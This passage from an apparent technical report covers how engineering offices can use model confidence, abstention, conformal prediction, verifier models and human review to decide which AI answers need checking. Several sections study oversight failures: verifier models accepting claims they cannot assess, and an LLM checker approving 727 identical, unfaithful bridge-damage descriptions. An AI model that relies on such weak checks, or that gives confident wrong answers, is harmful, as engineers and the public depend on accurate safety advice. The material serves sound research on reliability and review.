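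The objection doesn't show that accuracy is enough. Inflated confidence still lets about three times as many errors through. If the office gives the new model five times as much work, which seems likely if the model is that good, about 64 errors will again get through. Engineers may also check less after a long run of right answers, and more of the remaining errors may be ones the model repeats consistently.

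### Solvers and compulsory checks

Some answers need no confidence figure because software can check them. If an office runs every beam calculation through a validated solver, the confidence the model reported for an answer of 30 kNm matters little. The case for reporting calibration separately is therefore limited to answers that software can't verify.

In safety-critical work, many of the most dangerous errors are ones a solver can't catch. A solver would accept the wrong load for an archive, because it can't determine that the room will hold records or which country's annex applies. A calibration test for an office with good solvers should therefore concentrate on loads, supports, code clauses and hazard ratings, and can skip the arithmetic.

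A stricter reply is that engineers must check every recommendation anyway, as the Institution of Structural Engineers' guidance on looking up every equation implies. If an office gives every answer the same full check, confidence no longer decides what gets checked, and the argument's main premise no longer holds. For that office, the model's accuracy and the share of errors that the checks catch are nearly all that matters.

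But the reply fails for most offices because they don't have time to follow the rule. Fully checking all 1,000 recommendations would take 2,000 hours, compared with 625 for the office that used good confidence figures. Full checks would miss ten errors instead of 22, but each additional error caught would take about 115 extra hours. That may be worth it for floor loads. For less serious questions, engineers will probably check some answers quickly and others properly whatever the rule requires, and how sure an answer sounds is likely to influence which check it gets.

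### Expected cost as a single measure

A tester could publish one figure for what the model's errors and the checks on them would cost, instead of reporting accuracy, calibration and ranking ability separately. This figure would account for the severity of errors, which the ordinary measures ignore, and it is the right basis for an office's own decision.

A single published score combining accuracy and calibration doesn't work, because the best model depends on the consequences of an error. Suppose an engineering office spends 625 hours on review and misses 22 errors when it uses a model with good confidence figures, but spends 222 hours and misses 64 errors when the figures are inflated. If each missed error takes five hours to fix, the totals are 735 and 542 hours, so the model with inflated confidence takes less time overall. If each takes 100 hours, the totals are 2,825 and 6,622 hours,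 and that model takes far more.

An office correcting paint schedules and one designing floors could therefore both be right to rank the same two models in opposite orders. A developer can't know either office's prices or how many errors its checks catch. Even with those numbers, the developer would still have to measure the model's confidence on right and wrong answers before calculating the expected cost.

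Developers could instead publish the subject, the model's confidence and whether the answer was right for each question. They could withhold the questions themselves to keep a test private. Any office could then apply its own prices and calculate accuracy, ECE and ranking ability for the subjects it deals with.

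## When a model should answer, ask or decline

An office that knows the cost of its errors and reviews can calculate how confident a model must be before anyone acts on an answer without a full review. Chow (1970) used this kind of calculation in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* to derive the best rule for a pattern recognition system that may refuse to classify an input.

### The threshold rule

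Let p be the probability that an answer is right, C the cost of an escaped error and d the cost of a review. Acting on the answer without a review has an expected loss of (1 − p) × C. A review costs d, assuming for now that the reviewer catches every error. The office should therefore skip the review only when

(1 − p) × C ≤ d, or p ≥ 1 − d/C

If a review costs $500 and an escaped error costs $100,000, the threshold is 1 − 500/100,000, or 0.995. An answer with a 99% chance of being right has an expected loss of $1,000, twice the cost of the review.

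| Cost of an escaped error | Confidence needed to skip a $500 review | Highest acceptable error rate |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0.5 | 1 in 2 |
| $10,000 | 0.95 | 1 in 20 |
| $100,000 | 0.995 | 1 in 200 |
| $10 million | 0.99995 | 1 in 20,000 |

By the rule of three, supporting the 0.995 threshold takes about 600 independent answers at that confidence level without an error. The last threshold, about 0.99995, would take about 60,000, so no office could verify it. If a mistake could bring down a building, the office should therefore review every answer, however confident the model is.

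The cost of a review includes the cost of waiting for it. Suppose a plant operator is deciding whether to restart a pump, and an hour's wait for an engineer would do $40,000 of damage. With the same $100,000 cost of an error, the threshold falls to 0.6, even though the model's advice is no more reliable than before.

The rule fails badly if the model is overconfident. Suppose a model gives 0.998 confidence to a group of answers and 98% of them are right, a gap that would look very small in a test report. At the stated confidence, each answer has an expected loss of $200, so the office skips the $500 review. The real expected loss is 0.02 × $100,000 = $2,000, four times the cost of the review. Over 1,000 such answers, the office would save $500,000 on reviews and lose about $2 million to errors.

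An office doesn't need the model's confidence to be accurate at every level. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, when the threshold is 0.8, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. An office with a threshold of 0.995 should therefore test calibration mostly by grading answers with confidence near or above that level. Answers with 60% confidence go to review whether they are right 50% or 70% of the time.

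One threshold may not suit every subject. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of input. An engineering office could set one for mechanics and another for national annexes. Calibration can differ widely between subjects. When Zong and colleagues tested the older GPT-4o mini, its expected calibration error (ECE) was about 0.13 on biology questions and 0.48 on engineering ones.

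### Coverage and the errors that remain

Many engineers would rather not put a price on an injury. They can instead set the highest error rate they will accept among unreviewed answers, and have the system answer as many questions as it can within that limit. If review time is limited, they can fix the coverage, which is the share of questions the system answers, and aim for the fewest errors. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that both approaches lead to the same kind of rule as Chow's. Under each approach, the system answers when the expected loss is below a cut-off and declines when it is above, and the approaches differ only in where they set the cut-off.

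Raising the cut-off for confidence usually lowers both coverage and the error rate. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, describe this trade-off as a curve, with coverage on one axis and the error rate among answered questions on the other. The model that gave 95%, 80% or 60% confidence to 100 answers has only three points on its curve:

| Answers accepted | Coverage | Wrong answers accepted | Error rate | Error rate with perfect ranking |
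|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% confidence only | 60% | 9 | 15% | 0% |
| 95% and 80% | 90% | 18 | 20% | 13% |
| All | 100% | 22 | 22% | 22% |

The last column shows the results for the same 100 answers if every right answer had higher confidence than every wrong one. The system could then give all 78 right answers before making an error. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) uses this ideal as a benchmark and attributes the shortfall from it to several causes, including inherently unpredictable questions, a weak model, poor ranking and a change in the data.

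They also show that temperature scaling barely reduces the shortfall, since it rarely reorders the answers. It therefore doesn't help an office that accepts the most confident 60% of answers. An office that uses the cost rule still needs it, however, to read 0.995 as a probability.

Ties in confidence are awkward for either kind of office. To reach an error rate of 18%, this system would have to accept all 60 answers at 95% confidence and a random half of the 30 at 80%. Franc and colleagues include this kind of random choice in their optimal rule. It gives the right error rate on average, but few engineers would want to choose at random which loads get reviewed. The system also can't reliably get its error rate below 15%, because its confidence doesn't distinguish the nine wrong answers at 95% from the 51 right ones.

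A system held to a very low error rate can end up answering almost nothing. El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that, in general, no method can guarantee both zero errors and useful coverage. In simpler cases, their method achieves zero errors by answering only when every rule that fits the training examples gives the same answer. This works because they assume one of those rules is exactly right. Agreement among several language models does not guarantee a correct answer, because all of them may have learned the same superseded clause.

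Selective answering is more practical when a small error rate is allowed. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) present a method that lets the user choose an error rate, then sets the confidence threshold for answering so that the rate is met with high probability. On ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, they guaranteed an error rate of 2% with 99.9% probability while answering almost 60% of the time. However, they counted an answer as right if the correct label was among the system's top five guesses, a standard far too lenient for advice on floor loads.

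### Conformal prediction

A system can give a range or a short list that contains the truth at a chosen rate, instead of accepting or declining a single answer. Conformal prediction can do this without assuming that the model's own confidence is accurate. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) credits the method's development to decades of work by Vovk and collaborators.

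Suppose an office wants ranges that contain a foundation's actual settlement 90% of the time.

1. It collects 99 completed foundations with measured settlements, none of which it used to build or adjust the system.
2. It asks the model to estimate each settlement and records the size of the error in millimetres. These errors are the scores.
3. It sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest, which might be 12 mm.
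4. For a new foundation, it adds and subtracts 12 mm from the model's estimate. An estimate of 25 mm becomes a range of 13 to 37 mm.

The 90th score works because the new foundation's error is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places when all the errors are sorted from smallest to largest, provided the foundation is of the same kind as the other 99. The new error therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, and so no larger than the 90th of the original scores.

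With n scores and a permitted miss rate of α, the office takes the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. For 99.5% ranges, the office would need at least 199 scores. With only 99, the formula gives position 100, which is beyond the last score.

The same method works for categories. For a car hazard, the score could be 1 minus the probability the model gave the correct safety level. If the 90th smallest score is 0.85, the system lists every level with a probability of at least 0.15. A hazard with probabilities of 0.55 for QM, 0.25 for A, 0.16 for B and 0.04 for C would get the list "QM, A or B". The system could pass a hazard to an engineer if its list has more than one level, and answer the rest itself.

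If the system answers by itself whenever a list has a single level, more than 10% of those answers may be wrong. The 90% guarantee applies to all the lists together, including the long ones that almost always contain the right level. If half the lists have a single level and all the misses fall among them, 20% of the answers the system gives by itself will be wrong. The office needs to measure the error rate of the single-level lists separately.

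The guarantee is also an average over projects, so a 90% overall rate could be 95% on clay and 60% on peat. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* reports a proof that no method can guarantee the rate for every individual input when the data may follow any continuous distribution. An office can still calibrate clay and peat separately if it has enough completed foundations on each.

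The guarantee also doesn't carry over to a different kind of project. If the original errors follow a normal distribution and 90% of them are within 12 mm, doubling their spread leaves only about 59% within 12 mm. An office that calibrated on clay and started working on peat might see a similar drop, and the method would not detect it. Some variants adjust for a changed mix of inputs, but they can't correct for a new edition of a code that makes the old answers wrong.

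### Asking for missing information

A question can also leave out information the model needs to answer it. If an engineer asks what load a floor must carry without saying that the room will hold records, the model can't know to give the load for an archive. Passing the question to a reviewer would only cause a delay, because the reviewer would have to ask what the room is for.

Asking usually costs little. Suppose it takes $5 of the engineer's time, and the reply raises the chance of a right answer to 99.8%. The total expected cost is $5 plus $200, compared with $500 for a review. A reply that doesn't bring the answer above the threshold wastes the $5. Each useful reply saves $300 before the cost of asking, so asking saves money on average if more than one reply in 60 is useful.

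Some missing facts are expensive to obtain. Answering a question about a foundation may require a borehole, which is worth drilling only if it is likely to prevent a costlier mistake or an unnecessarily large foundation. When a missing fact has only a few possible values, the system can answer for each one instead of asking, for example by giving the load for an office and the load for an archive.

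A model's confidence does not reliably fall when something is missing from a question. In a 2026 experiment with 500 medical questions, researchers deleted the correct option, so the models should have recognised that they could not answer. They also reworded prompts to make the clinical picture less certain. Accuracy fell as uncertainty grew, but confidence did not fall to match, and some models still gave confident wrong answers when no option was correct. Deleting an option is different from leaving out a soil report, but in both cases a model has to notice that the question lacks what it needs.

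AbstentionBench, a 2025 benchmark by Kirichenko and colleagues, supports the same conclusion. Its subtitle states that reasoning models "fail on unanswerable questions". Zong and colleagues also cite it as evidence that changing the standing instructions can make a model decline more appropriately without retraining. Neither the benchmark nor the medical experiment used engineering questions.

An office could list the facts that each kind of question needs, so that it doesn't rely on the model to ask for them. A request for a floor load might require the country, the edition of the code and the use of the room, and ordinary software could block the request until the engineer had filled in all three. Naming the Hong Kong code raised most models' scores on fire safety questions, so at least one of these fields should help. A fixed list won't include a project's unusual features, such as a deep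 excavation next door, so the model should still be free to ask about anything else.

### Telling a model what errors cost

A developer can also explain the rewards and penalties to the model and let it decide whether to answer. Zong and colleagues tested this with a prompt called I-CALM. It includes a request for a confidence figure, a scoring rule (1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know"), and five short principles, such as telling the truth and making no assumptions without evidence.

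If the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns p − (1 − p) points on average. That exceeds 0.4 only when p is above 0.7, so the prompt implicitly sets a 70% threshold for answering.

On the PopQA general knowledge test, GPT-5 mini answered 97% of the questions when simply asked, and 53% of those answers were wrong. With I-CALM it answered 56%, and 36% of those answers were wrong. Whenever the model declined, the researchers had it give its best guess anyway, and they found that it had declined 64% of the questions it would have got wrong and 19% of those it would have got right. An office could use the same method to find out how many correct answers its own system withholds.

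A simpler method did slightly better for this model. The researchers asked for a confidence figure without mentioning points or principles, and kept the most confident 56% of the answers, of which 32% were wrong. I-CALM had a small advantage over this method for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and a larger one for a small Llama model. Just telling the models to say "I don't know" when uncertain had very different effects on each. Gemini still answered 70% of the questions, GPT-5 mini answered 29% and Llama answered almost none.

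The models also adjust too little when the stakes change. When Zong and colleagues raised the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 point to 100, the implied confidence threshold for answering rose from 70% to 99.4%, close to the 99.5% in the floor example. GPT-5 mini still answered 69% of the questions, and about 42% of its answers were wrong, almost the same share as with the smaller penalty. In another variation, "I don't know" earned 40 points and a right answer earned 1, so the best policy was to decline every question. The model still answered about two-thirds of the questions it could get right.

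An office should therefore not rely on a warning such as "a mistake here could kill someone" to make the model use the right threshold for answering. It is safer to have the model state its confidence, correct that figure using answers already marked right or wrong, and apply the threshold in ordinary software.

### Having a second model challenge the answer

A system can decide whether to answer by having a second model test the first model's argument, rather than by relying on the first model's confidence. In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) had one model, the prover, give an answer supported by three to five checkable claims. A second model, the verifier, then accepted the argument, rejected it or challenged its weakest claim. After a challenge, the prover could defend the claim or change its answer. The system treated an answer as reliable only if the verifier accepted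 it and the prover had never changed it.

With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as prover and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as verifier, the system accepted 77% of the answers on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Of the accepted answers, 84% were right, compared with 52% of the rest. Running Sonnet eight times and accepting only unanimous answers worked better. This method accepted answers to 72% of the questions, and 92% of those were right, but it took eight calls per question instead of about three.

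The two methods caught different errors. Sonnet's eight runs agreed on 12 wrong answers, and the verifier's questioning kept the system from accepting eight of them. Similar questioning might expose mistakes like the beam answer of 30 kNm, which the model repeated nine times in ten, by challenging it to explain why the ends of a simply supported beam should behave as if they were built into walls. When Sedoc and colleagues accepted only the answers that passed both tests, 96% were right, at 54% coverage.

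Under Chow's rule, these results justify skipping the review only if the loss from an undetected error is less than 1/e times the loss from doing a review, where e is the error rate among accepted answers.

| Method and questions | Coverage | Right among accepted answers | Skipping review pays if an error costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-CALM, GPT-5 mini, PopQA | 56% | 64.5% | 3 reviews |
| Stated confidence, GPT-5 mini, PopQA | 56% | 67.7% | 3 reviews |
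| Sonnet questioned by Haiku, GPQA | 77% | 84.2% | 6 reviews |
| Eight unanimous Sonnet runs, GPQA | 72% | 91.5% | 12 reviews |
| Both Sonnet tests, GPQA | 54% | 96.3% | 27 reviews |
| GPT-5.4 questioned by GPT-5.4-mini, GPQA | 43% | 97.6% | 42 reviews |

In the floor example, an error is treated as 200 times as bad as a review. None of these systems could safely skip the review there, although results might be better with newer models or easier questions. The PopQA and GPQA rows use very different questions, so the table doesn't rank the methods.

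The results on engineering questions are worse. Sedoc and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5, with Gemini 3.1 Pro as verifier, on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set of expert questions. Across 513 questions, 59% of the answers the system accepted were right, compared with 31% of the others. But on the 25 engineering questions, five of the 16 accepted answers were right, compared with five of the other nine. With so few questions, the reversal could easily be chance, but it gives an engineer no reason to trust the verifier's approval.

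With a weaker pair of models, Sonnet as prover and Haiku as verifier, accepted answers were right less often than the others across the whole exam (15% compared with 22%). Sedoc and colleagues think Haiku challenged claims it partly understood and accepted those it couldn't assess. A verifier that knows nothing about a national annex might accept an invented clause for the same reason, so an office should test a verifier on marked questions from each subject before relying on it.

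### Deferring single steps to a larger model

An AI agent that works through a task in steps can defer one step and continue with the rest. In *ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026), a small, cheap model made most of an agent's decisions. It proposed an action at each step, but a large model chose the action instead if the small model's token probabilities showed too much uncertainty. The researchers used 100 practice tasks to set the uncertainty threshold so that the agent would call the large model about five times per task.

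The test used 400 simulated household tasks, such as finding an object, heating it and putting it somewhere. The small model, Qwen3-80B, completed 68% of the tasks by itself, and the large one, GPT-5.2, completed 78%. Together they completed 81%, with the large model making about 15% of the decisions. The difference between 81% and 78% is within the margin of error, but using both models cost $16, compared with $45 for GPT-5.2 alone.

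Much of the gain came from using the large model some of the time. The agent completed 77% of the tasks when it called the large model at random steps, so choosing the steps by uncertainty added only about four percentage points. In a second test, finding a key and reaching a goal on a grid, deferral raised success from 86% to 95%, but GPT-5.2 alone reached 99%. Saving money on the large model therefore made the agent somewhat less reliable in that test.

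The timing of the deferrals is a bigger concern for plant operation. In the household tasks, the agent called the large model mostly in the later steps. Piatrashyn and colleagues explain that the small model became more uncertain as an unsuccessful attempt went on. A simulated household robot can waste a few steps before getting help, but an agent that opens the wrong valve may not be able to undo the mistake. A plant should require approval before any action that may be irreversible, regardless of the model's confidence, and use an uncertainty threshold only for reversible steps.

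Deferral also helps only if the larger model or the person would decide differently. Lin and colleagues argue that the decision to step in during a long task should depend on whether doing so now would change the outcome, rather than on how likely the task is to fail. If the small model is unsure about a clause in a new annex that the larger model hasn't seen either, the agent should look up the annex or ask the engineer for it.

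## How engineers review uncertain answers

An engineer's chance of catching an error in an answer referred to her depends on what she receives and what she does with it. Suppose a chatbot gives a load of 2.5 kilonewtons per square metre for an archive floor, with 60% confidence, and the office's software passes the answer to a senior engineer. If she gets only the figure and an "approve" button, she has little basis for judging the answer. She also needs the original question and drawings, the design code clause and edition behind the figure, any facts the model assumed, and the reason for the referral.

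The confidence figure should come with its record. "60%, from 12 right answers out of 20 on national annexes" is more useful than "60%", because she can see which subject the evidence covers and how thin it is. The reason for the referral tells her where to start:

| Reason for the referral | What the reviewer does first |
|---|---|
| Low confidence | Works out the answer without looking at the model's |
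| A missing fact, such as the use of the room | Asks the client, then has the system answer again |
| Two models disagree | Finds the first input or step on which they differ |
| A mistake could injure someone | Does the full check, whatever the confidence |
| The office never tested the model on this kind of question | Sets the answer aside and starts from scratch |

Without a reason, she might spend an hour recalculating a floor when the only problem is that nobody said what the room was for.

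### Calculating before reading

An engineer who reviews the archive answer by reading the model's reasoning will find that the clause exists, that it gives 2.5, and that the arithmetic is right. She may miss that the clause covers offices, because nothing in the reasoning draws attention to it. She could instead start from the drawings, notice that the room will hold records, and look up the load herself before opening the model's answer. The error is then obvious when she compares the model's 2.5 with her own 7.5.

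Reading the model's answer is quicker than working the problem independently, and it catches invented clauses and unit errors well. Designing a whole floor independently could take days. As a sensible compromise, the reviewer can work out only the inputs that everything else depends on, such as the load, the supports and the edition of the code, before reading the answer. Software can enforce this order by hiding the model's answer until she has entered her own.

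If an engineer works out an answer independently and it matches the model's, the match is strong evidence that the answer is right. Suppose the model is wrong on 10% of questions and the engineer on 5%, their errors are independent, and when both are wrong they give the same figure one time in ten. Then only about one in 1,700 matching answers is wrong. But if both also take the same value from a superseded code on 1% of questions, about one in 80 matching answers is wrong. The engineer should therefore get her figure from the current code, not from the document the model cited.

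If the two answers differ, someone has to find out why. Averaging 2.5 and 7.5 gives 5, which is still far too low for an archive.

### Matching the check to the consequences

Few offices can check every answer with an independent calculation, and British road authorities faced the same problem with bridges. The UK government began requiring independent approval of road structures in the 1970s, after several bridges around the world had failed, according to Designing Buildings' *Design and Check Certificates*. Under National Highways' *CG 300 Technical approval of highway structures* (2025), the designer proposes one of four categories for each structure, and the category determines how independent the checker must be.

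| Category | Typical bridges | Who checks the design |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Single spans under 5 m | Another engineer, who may be from the design team |
| 1 | Simple single spans from 5 m to just under 20 m | Another engineer, who may be from the design team |
| 2 | Anything outside the other categories | A separate team, which may be in the same organisation |
| 3 | Spans over 50 m, movable bridges, novel designs, difficult foundations | A team from another organisation |

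The boundaries between categories are flexible. The approving authority considers the consequences of failure, the complexity of the design and the cost over the structure's life. If the designer of a small bridge wants to depart from the standard, the authority will typically move the bridge up to category 2.

The checker must build a separate analytical model and must not exchange calculation sheets with the designer. The two may use different methods and may compare results as they work. If they can't resolve a disagreement, they must report it to the authority immediately.

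The designer and the checker both work from a document of agreed criteria that includes the loads, so a wrong load for the archive floor in that document would enter both sets of calculations. National Highways deals with this problem by having the authority appraise the criteria, but not the calculations. The approved criteria expire after three years if construction hasn't started, so someone has to look at an old load again. An office that uses a chatbot could divide the work in the same way, with one engineer approving the loads, supports and code edition, and another checking the calculations based on them.

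A newer version of CG 300 has replaced the February 2025 version. The Standards for Highways website lists it among 52 standards amended to match updated construction contract documents, so there is little reason to expect different check categories.

The Institution of Structural Engineers has applied the categories to language models. For categories 0 and 1, a designer may use a model to look for omissions in her own work, but a competent chartered engineer must then check the work and accept responsibility for it. For categories 2 and 3, the designer must record which model she used, and the checker should not use that model or any tool built on it. This is a good minimum, but models from different companies also share many errors, so consulting the design code gives a more independent check than using a different chatbot.

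An office can't use complexity to decide which AI advice to review. Looking up the load for an archive takes a few minutes, but someone outside the design team should still check the answer.

### Reviewers who miss errors

The basic threshold rule assumed that a reviewer catches every error. Suppose instead that she misses a share m of them. Reviewing an answer that has a probability p of being right then has an expected loss of d + (1 − p) × m × C, where d is still the cost of a review and C the cost of an escaped error. The office should skip the review only when

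(1 − p) × C ≤ d + (1 − p) × m × C, or p ≥ 1 − d/(C(1 − m))

If a review costs $500, an error costs $100,000 and the reviewer misses 20% of errors, the threshold is 1 − 500/80,000, or 0.99375, compared with 0.995 for a perfect reviewer.

| Share of errors missed | Confidence needed to skip the review | Expected loss from reviewing an answer that is 99% likely to be right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.995 | $500 |
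| 20% | 0.99375 | $700 |
| 50% | 0.99 | $1,000 |
| 90% | 0.95 | $1,400 |

Without a review, the expected loss on that answer is $1,000. A reviewer who misses half the errors reduces that loss by $500, which is no more than her fee.

The threshold is lower because review has become less useful, so it gives no reason to trust the model more. Suppose an answer is 99.4% likely to be right. With a perfect reviewer, the office reviews it at a cost of $500. With a reviewer who misses 20% of errors, reviewing it has an expected loss of $620, so the office skips the review and accepts an expected loss of $600. This is $100 worse than with the perfect reviewer, although the answer is equally reliable in both cases.

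Improving the review is often the better investment. If an answer is 90% likely to be right and a missed error costs $100,000, cutting the share of errors the review misses from 20% to 10% saves an average of 0.1 × 0.1 × $100,000, or $1,000. The office could double its spending on that review and still save money.

A second reviewer can also be worth paying for if an error would be expensive enough. Suppose an error would cost $10 million and the answer is 99% likely to be right. After the first review, the expected loss from a missed error is still $20,000. A second reviewer who independently catches 80% of what the first missed reduces that by $16,000 and costs $500. If the error would cost only $100,000, the second review saves $160, which is less than its price. Both calculations hold only if the second reviewer doesn't tend to miss the same errors as the first, which is a good reason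 to use another organisation for category 3 bridges.

Reviewers can also make right answers wrong. If a reviewer wrongly changes 0.5% of right answers, the expected loss on an answer that is 99% likely to be right rises by about $495. If she also misses 20% of wrong answers, reviewing such an answer costs more than it saves once the fee is included. An engineer who wants to overrule the model should therefore have to cite a clause or a calculation.

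An office can estimate m, the share of errors its reviewers miss, by adding known errors to the review queue and counting how many are approved. It must remove these errors before anyone uses them. If a reviewer misses four of 20, the estimate is 20%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 44%. The planted errors should resemble real ones, because a reviewer who spots every misplaced decimal point may still approve a load that is quoted correctly but applies to the wrong kind of room.

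### How an AI draft narrows attention

The share of missed errors also depends on what the reviewer has already seen. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) models this for hazard analysis, in which engineers list the ways a system could hurt someone. Its example is a robot that cares for elderly people at home. An AI trained on general robotics might list collisions and mechanical failures but leave out a person with dementia who doesn't understand a warning signal. An engineer who starts from that list will probably check the collisions carefully and may never think of dementia.

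Siddique describes four ways in which a draft weakens the search for what it left out, and gives each an illustrative value:

- The draft defines what counts as a hazard, so the engineer considers only 80% of the possibilities.
- She spends most of her time verifying the listed hazards and only 30% looking for others.
- She doubts herself when she finds something the AI didn't, and keeps only 70% of such findings.
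- Managers see how fast the AI works and cut her time by 40%, leaving 60%.

The model multiplies these together. An engineer working alone finds 85% of hazards in the example, and the AI finds 65%. Her chance of finding a hazard that the AI missed is 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.85, or about 9%. Together they find 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.09, or 68%, which is 17 percentage points fewer than she would have found by herself. For this arrangement to match her working alone, the AI would have to find about 84% of hazards. (The paper prints 74%, but its formula gives 84%.)

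Siddique compares this with other arrangements. If the engineer finishes her own list before the AI looks for gaps, they find 90%. If three engineers and the AI all work separately and then combine their lists, they find 88%. But according to the formula, the AI adds less than a fifth of a percentage point to that second figure.

The comparison is also uneven, because Siddique's worked figures apply the 40% time cut only when the AI goes first. Using the same formulas with the same cut for everyone gives a different picture:

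| Way of working | Hazards found with full time | Hazards found with 40% less time |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer alone | 85% | 51% |
| AI first, then one engineer reviews | 70% | 68% |
| One engineer first, then the AI looks for gaps | 90% | 67% |
| One engineer and the AI separately | 84% | 76% |
| Three engineers and the AI separately | 88% | 85% |

An engineer with enough time should clearly answer before seeing the AI's draft. If she has to rush, answering first is no better than reviewing the draft, though both are better than working without the AI. Siddique expects managers to cut time less when engineers answer first, because the need for that time is easier to see. That may be true, but in this model changing the order doesn't help if the office still cuts the hours.

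Nobody has measured these values in safety engineering, as Siddique acknowledges. The model also assumes that an engineer with 30% of the time finds 30% as much, although the first hour of a search probably finds more than the last. It counts everything the AI finds as correct, but a real draft would contain false hazards that take time to reject.

The evidence supports the direction of the effect better than its size. Siddique cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who traced overreliance on automation to the way attention works rather than to carelessness. If they are right, telling reviewers to be careful won't achieve much. Siddique also cites a 2023 field experiment with 758 consultants. On work outside the AI's abilities, those with AI help did 19 percentage points worse than those without it. The consultants were not engineers, and the AI they used is now old.

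Tired reviewers are also likely to miss more errors. The Institution of Structural Engineers warns that if AI shrinks a design team, each remaining engineer may have more work and less support. In the office that took 1,000 recommendations from a model, the fully checked recommendations contained 80 errors, and reviewers missed 8. If overwork raised the share missed from 10% to 30%, they would miss 24, and the total number of undetected errors across the office would rise from 22 to 38. Limiting the number of reviews per day could prevent more errors than slightly improving the model.

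### Learning to defer

A confidence threshold refers the questions on which the model is unsure, including some on which the reviewer would do no better. Learning to defer is a way of training the referral rule to pick out the questions on which the person is better than the model. If h is the probability that the answer is right after a referral, the office should refer the question when

(h − p) × C > d

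The rule for an imperfect reviewer is a special case. If the reviewer misses a share m of errors and never changes a right answer to a wrong one, then h = 1 − m(1 − p), and the two rules give the same threshold.

The difference appears when her ability varies by subject. In this example, referral is cheap compared with an error, and the simple rule refers anything below 80% confidence:

| Question | Model right | Engineer right | Simple threshold | Learning to defer |
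|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook mechanics | 97.5% | 95% | Model answers | Model answers |
| National annex | 60% | 95% | Engineer answers | Engineer answers |
| Ground conditions in her own city | 85% | 97% | Model answers | Engineer answers |
| A foreign code she has never used | 60% | 50% | Engineer answers | Model answers |

The method helps most in the third row, because the model seems reliable enough there until someone compares it with a local expert. In the last row, neither the model nor the local expert should choose a floor load. A rule that can choose only between the two would let the model answer with a 40% chance of being wrong, so the system also needs to be able to send the question to a specialist.

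To train such a rule, an office needs a set of questions with known answers, the model's answer to each, and the engineer's unaided answer to each. It can then train one classifier to predict when the model will be right and another to predict when the engineer will be right, and compare their predictions. Alternatively, it can train a single system with "refer" as one of its possible outputs, and count a referral as right whenever the engineer was right.

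The main difficulty is collecting data on how accurately an engineer answers. A few hundred answers from one engineer take weeks of her time, and they may not predict how well her replacement would do. She probably also gave them without time pressure and without seeing the model's answer, while in daily use she works through a queue and sees an AI draft. Once the system is running, she answers only the questions it refers to her, so the office learns nothing new about how she would do on the rest. Sending her a few of those at random would fix this.

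Most offices will have to start with something simpler, such as a table showing whether engineers or the model do better on each subject. Siddique divides safety engineers' competence into knowledge of the domain, standards, operating experience, context and judgment, and considers language models strongest on standards and documentation. But in the water engineering test by Hu and colleagues, industry standards were among the large models' weakest subjects, so each office should fill in the table from its own marked answers.

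### Bridge repairs and hydrogen leaks

Referral rules can also fail without anyone noticing. Japan requires a close visual inspection of every road bridge every five years, and experienced inspectors are retiring faster than anyone can replace them. In *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language Models for Understanding Current Damage and Scoring Priority*, Yasuno (2026) trained a small model to describe the damage in inspection photographs. Fixed rules then turned each description into a repair priority from 1 to 5, so engineers could look at the most urgent bridges first.

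Before scoring, a filter rejected the descriptions for 73 of the 800 test cases, almost all because the text was too short or too repetitive. A second language model then checked the other 727 and approved them all.

All 727 descriptions received priority 3. Every one mentioned the main girder, and 724 mentioned exposed reinforcement, whatever the photograph showed. The filter checked only text length, repetition and the presence of damage words. The second model evaluated the text without the photograph, so it could not check whether a description matched the bridge.

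An engineer reviewing these results one at a time might well approve them, because exposed reinforcement on a main girder is a plausible finding. If she saw 50 of them side by side, she would notice the problem within a minute. Reviewers should look at batches as well as single answers. They should also rate a random sample of the photographs that passed the filter before seeing the priority the model assigned. They should not concentrate on the 73 rejected cases, because the filter rejected them for their wording and not for any danger to the bridge.

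In an operating plant, a person may have only seconds to review a warning. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) presents a system for ships taking on compressed hydrogen as fuel. The system, which doesn't use a language model, estimates the size of a leak from the first ten seconds of sensor readings, then forecasts how the gas will spread and shows a range around each forecast.

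If the forecast approaches the lower flammability limit, about 4% hydrogen in air, the system recommends steps such as slowing the fuelling or starting the ventilation, and the operator decides whether to take them. A separate shutdown system that doesn't use AI closes the valves if sensor readings reach the limit, regardless of the forecast or the operator's decision. This provides a backup if the operator wrongly dismisses a warning, which an engineer who approves a wrong floor load usually doesn't have.

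Flehmig and colleagues' tests also show why accuracy isn't enough for a reviewer. Two versions of the forecasting model had almost the same average error, 0.0207 and 0.0209 as a fraction of the air. But one gave ranges that were much too narrow and often missed the true concentration in larger leaks. It scored 12.7 on a measure that penalises confident misses, where lower is better, while the other scored −1.2. The narrow ranges would have misled an operator about how far to trust the forecasts.

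The version they chose has the opposite fault, because its ranges are too wide. Its 95% ranges contained 99.0% of the readings, and its 50% ranges contained 88.3%. Flehmig and colleagues call this well calibrated but conservative, though "underconfident" would be more accurate. The 95% ranges were 12.8 percentage points wide on average, more than three times the flammability limit. They may be narrower at low concentrations. If they aren't, many forecasts will include both safe and flammable concentrations.

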